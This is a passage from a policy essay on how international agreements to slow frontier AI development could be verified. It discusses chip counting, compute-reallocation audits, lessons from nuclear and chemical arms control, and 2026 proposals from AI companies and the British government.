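An agreement could instead limit the total number of chips, or require owners to keep all large groups of them at registered sites. Any unregistered group would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a hidden group was big enough to matter. Hidden groups would be no easier to find, however. Such an agreement would also restrict the chips that serve customers, giving up much of the benefit of AI along with the risk. Powerful chips made for computer games and other consumer uses could become a loophole.

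Restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose, addresses the cause, since the compute needed stops falling if nobody finds better methods. But an idea for a better algorithm may need only a few people and a whiteboard, and inspectors looking for forbidden ideas would have to watch scientists more than machines. Telling permitted from forbidden work in a germ laboratory is a similar problem, although large experiments to test AI ideas would at least use many chips.

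Another approach would limit what companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that each company log all its computing, sort it into work that makes models more capable and work that does not, and publish the shares about every two weeks for an outside auditor to check. In their example of a slowdown, the share used to make models more capable would fall from about two-thirds to 20%, and just over half of the chips would serve customers. Companies would keep their income, which makes the plan easier to accept. But much research improves both safety and capability, and a company could mislabel it or rent chips elsewhere. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%, but nobody has tried these measures on a company determined to cheat.

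All four replies delay the problem, and the table shows roughly for how long. If inspectors can reliably find hidden groups of 5,300 chips, they can guard against today's 10²⁶ result for about a year. If they can find groups of 880, they have two years, and each further year requires them to find groups one-sixth the size. A temporary agreement could be worthwhile if governments used the time well, but a permanent one based only on counting chips looks unrealistic at this rate of progress.

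### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Baker draws "qualified optimism" from the nuclear record. He considers likely objections to inspecting AI chips and finds that states accepted similar or worse problems in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, despite their worries about secrecy. States also worried about cost, but his rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below that of nuclear safeguards. They had no precedents at first and built strong systems on weaker ones. For example, inspections of medium-range missiles came before those of long-range missiles.

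His optimism depends on researchers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments setting up an initial system that they can quickly extend. Neither had happened by late 2026. The six-layer proposal lists much of the research needed for the chip checks, and the initial system depends on a government being willing to start it.

Others think the comparison misleads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and that nobody has an equivalent for the harm an AI model might do. Researchers are trying to work out how a model reaches its answers by studying its weights, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz also cite three differences noted by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison: private companies lead AI development,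 the technology is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes much faster than negotiators work.

The point about small laboratories is exaggerated for the most advanced models, which still take tens of thousands of chips to train, but it becomes truer each year as the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. The lack of a physical measurement is a serious problem for rules on what a model can do, but less so for rules on the size of a training run, because inspectors can at least count chips and measure power.

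Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise similar doubts but still want an inspectorate. They contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with a group of chips that can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a finished weapon against a piece of equipment. The ingredients of nerve agents do have civilian uses, and inspectors deal with this by tracing quantities. More practically, they point out that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 200 such engineers at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which is more than the whole 2026 budget of the test ban commission but a small sum for the AI industry.

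The three researchers also studied 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties. Agreements with many members used inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as agreements between two states, and those bodies relied far more on remote monitoring. The researchers therefore propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a sensible answer to the chemical weapons treaty's unused challenge inspections, but it would produce many false alarms. If the organisation monitored 5,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, inspectors would have to visit 50 innocent sites every month.

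Wan and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from the same history. They expect states to accept reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events sooner than deep access to models and training data. This fits the situation at the end of 2026, when companies were publishing some figures and admitting some outsiders, but no state had opened its data centres to a rival's inspectors.

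The nuclear cases seem a better guide to the politics and to finding hidden sites than to what inspectors would be looking for. They show how rivals can check a declaration without learning everything behind it. They are much less useful for setting a training threshold that may need to fall sixfold every year.

### What companies and governments asked for in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to help build their successors. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The letter did not call for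 an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and called this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Democratic countries would next agree on common standards, then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* published figures on how the company divides its compute, how well it oversees its AI agents and how much of its research AI carries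 out.

Evaluators of this kind resemble the American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk, except that a company invites them and can ask them to leave unless a law prevents it. They could detect a secret training run in the company that hosts them, but not one in another country.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines American legislation that would make some of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking its cooperation on safety, but the restrictions give China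 less reason to open its data centres to the United States. As a possible trade, Baker and colleagues suggest replacing some of the outright bans with reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips.

The British government wants to begin with principles. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that nations should agree to keep humans in control of AI, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.
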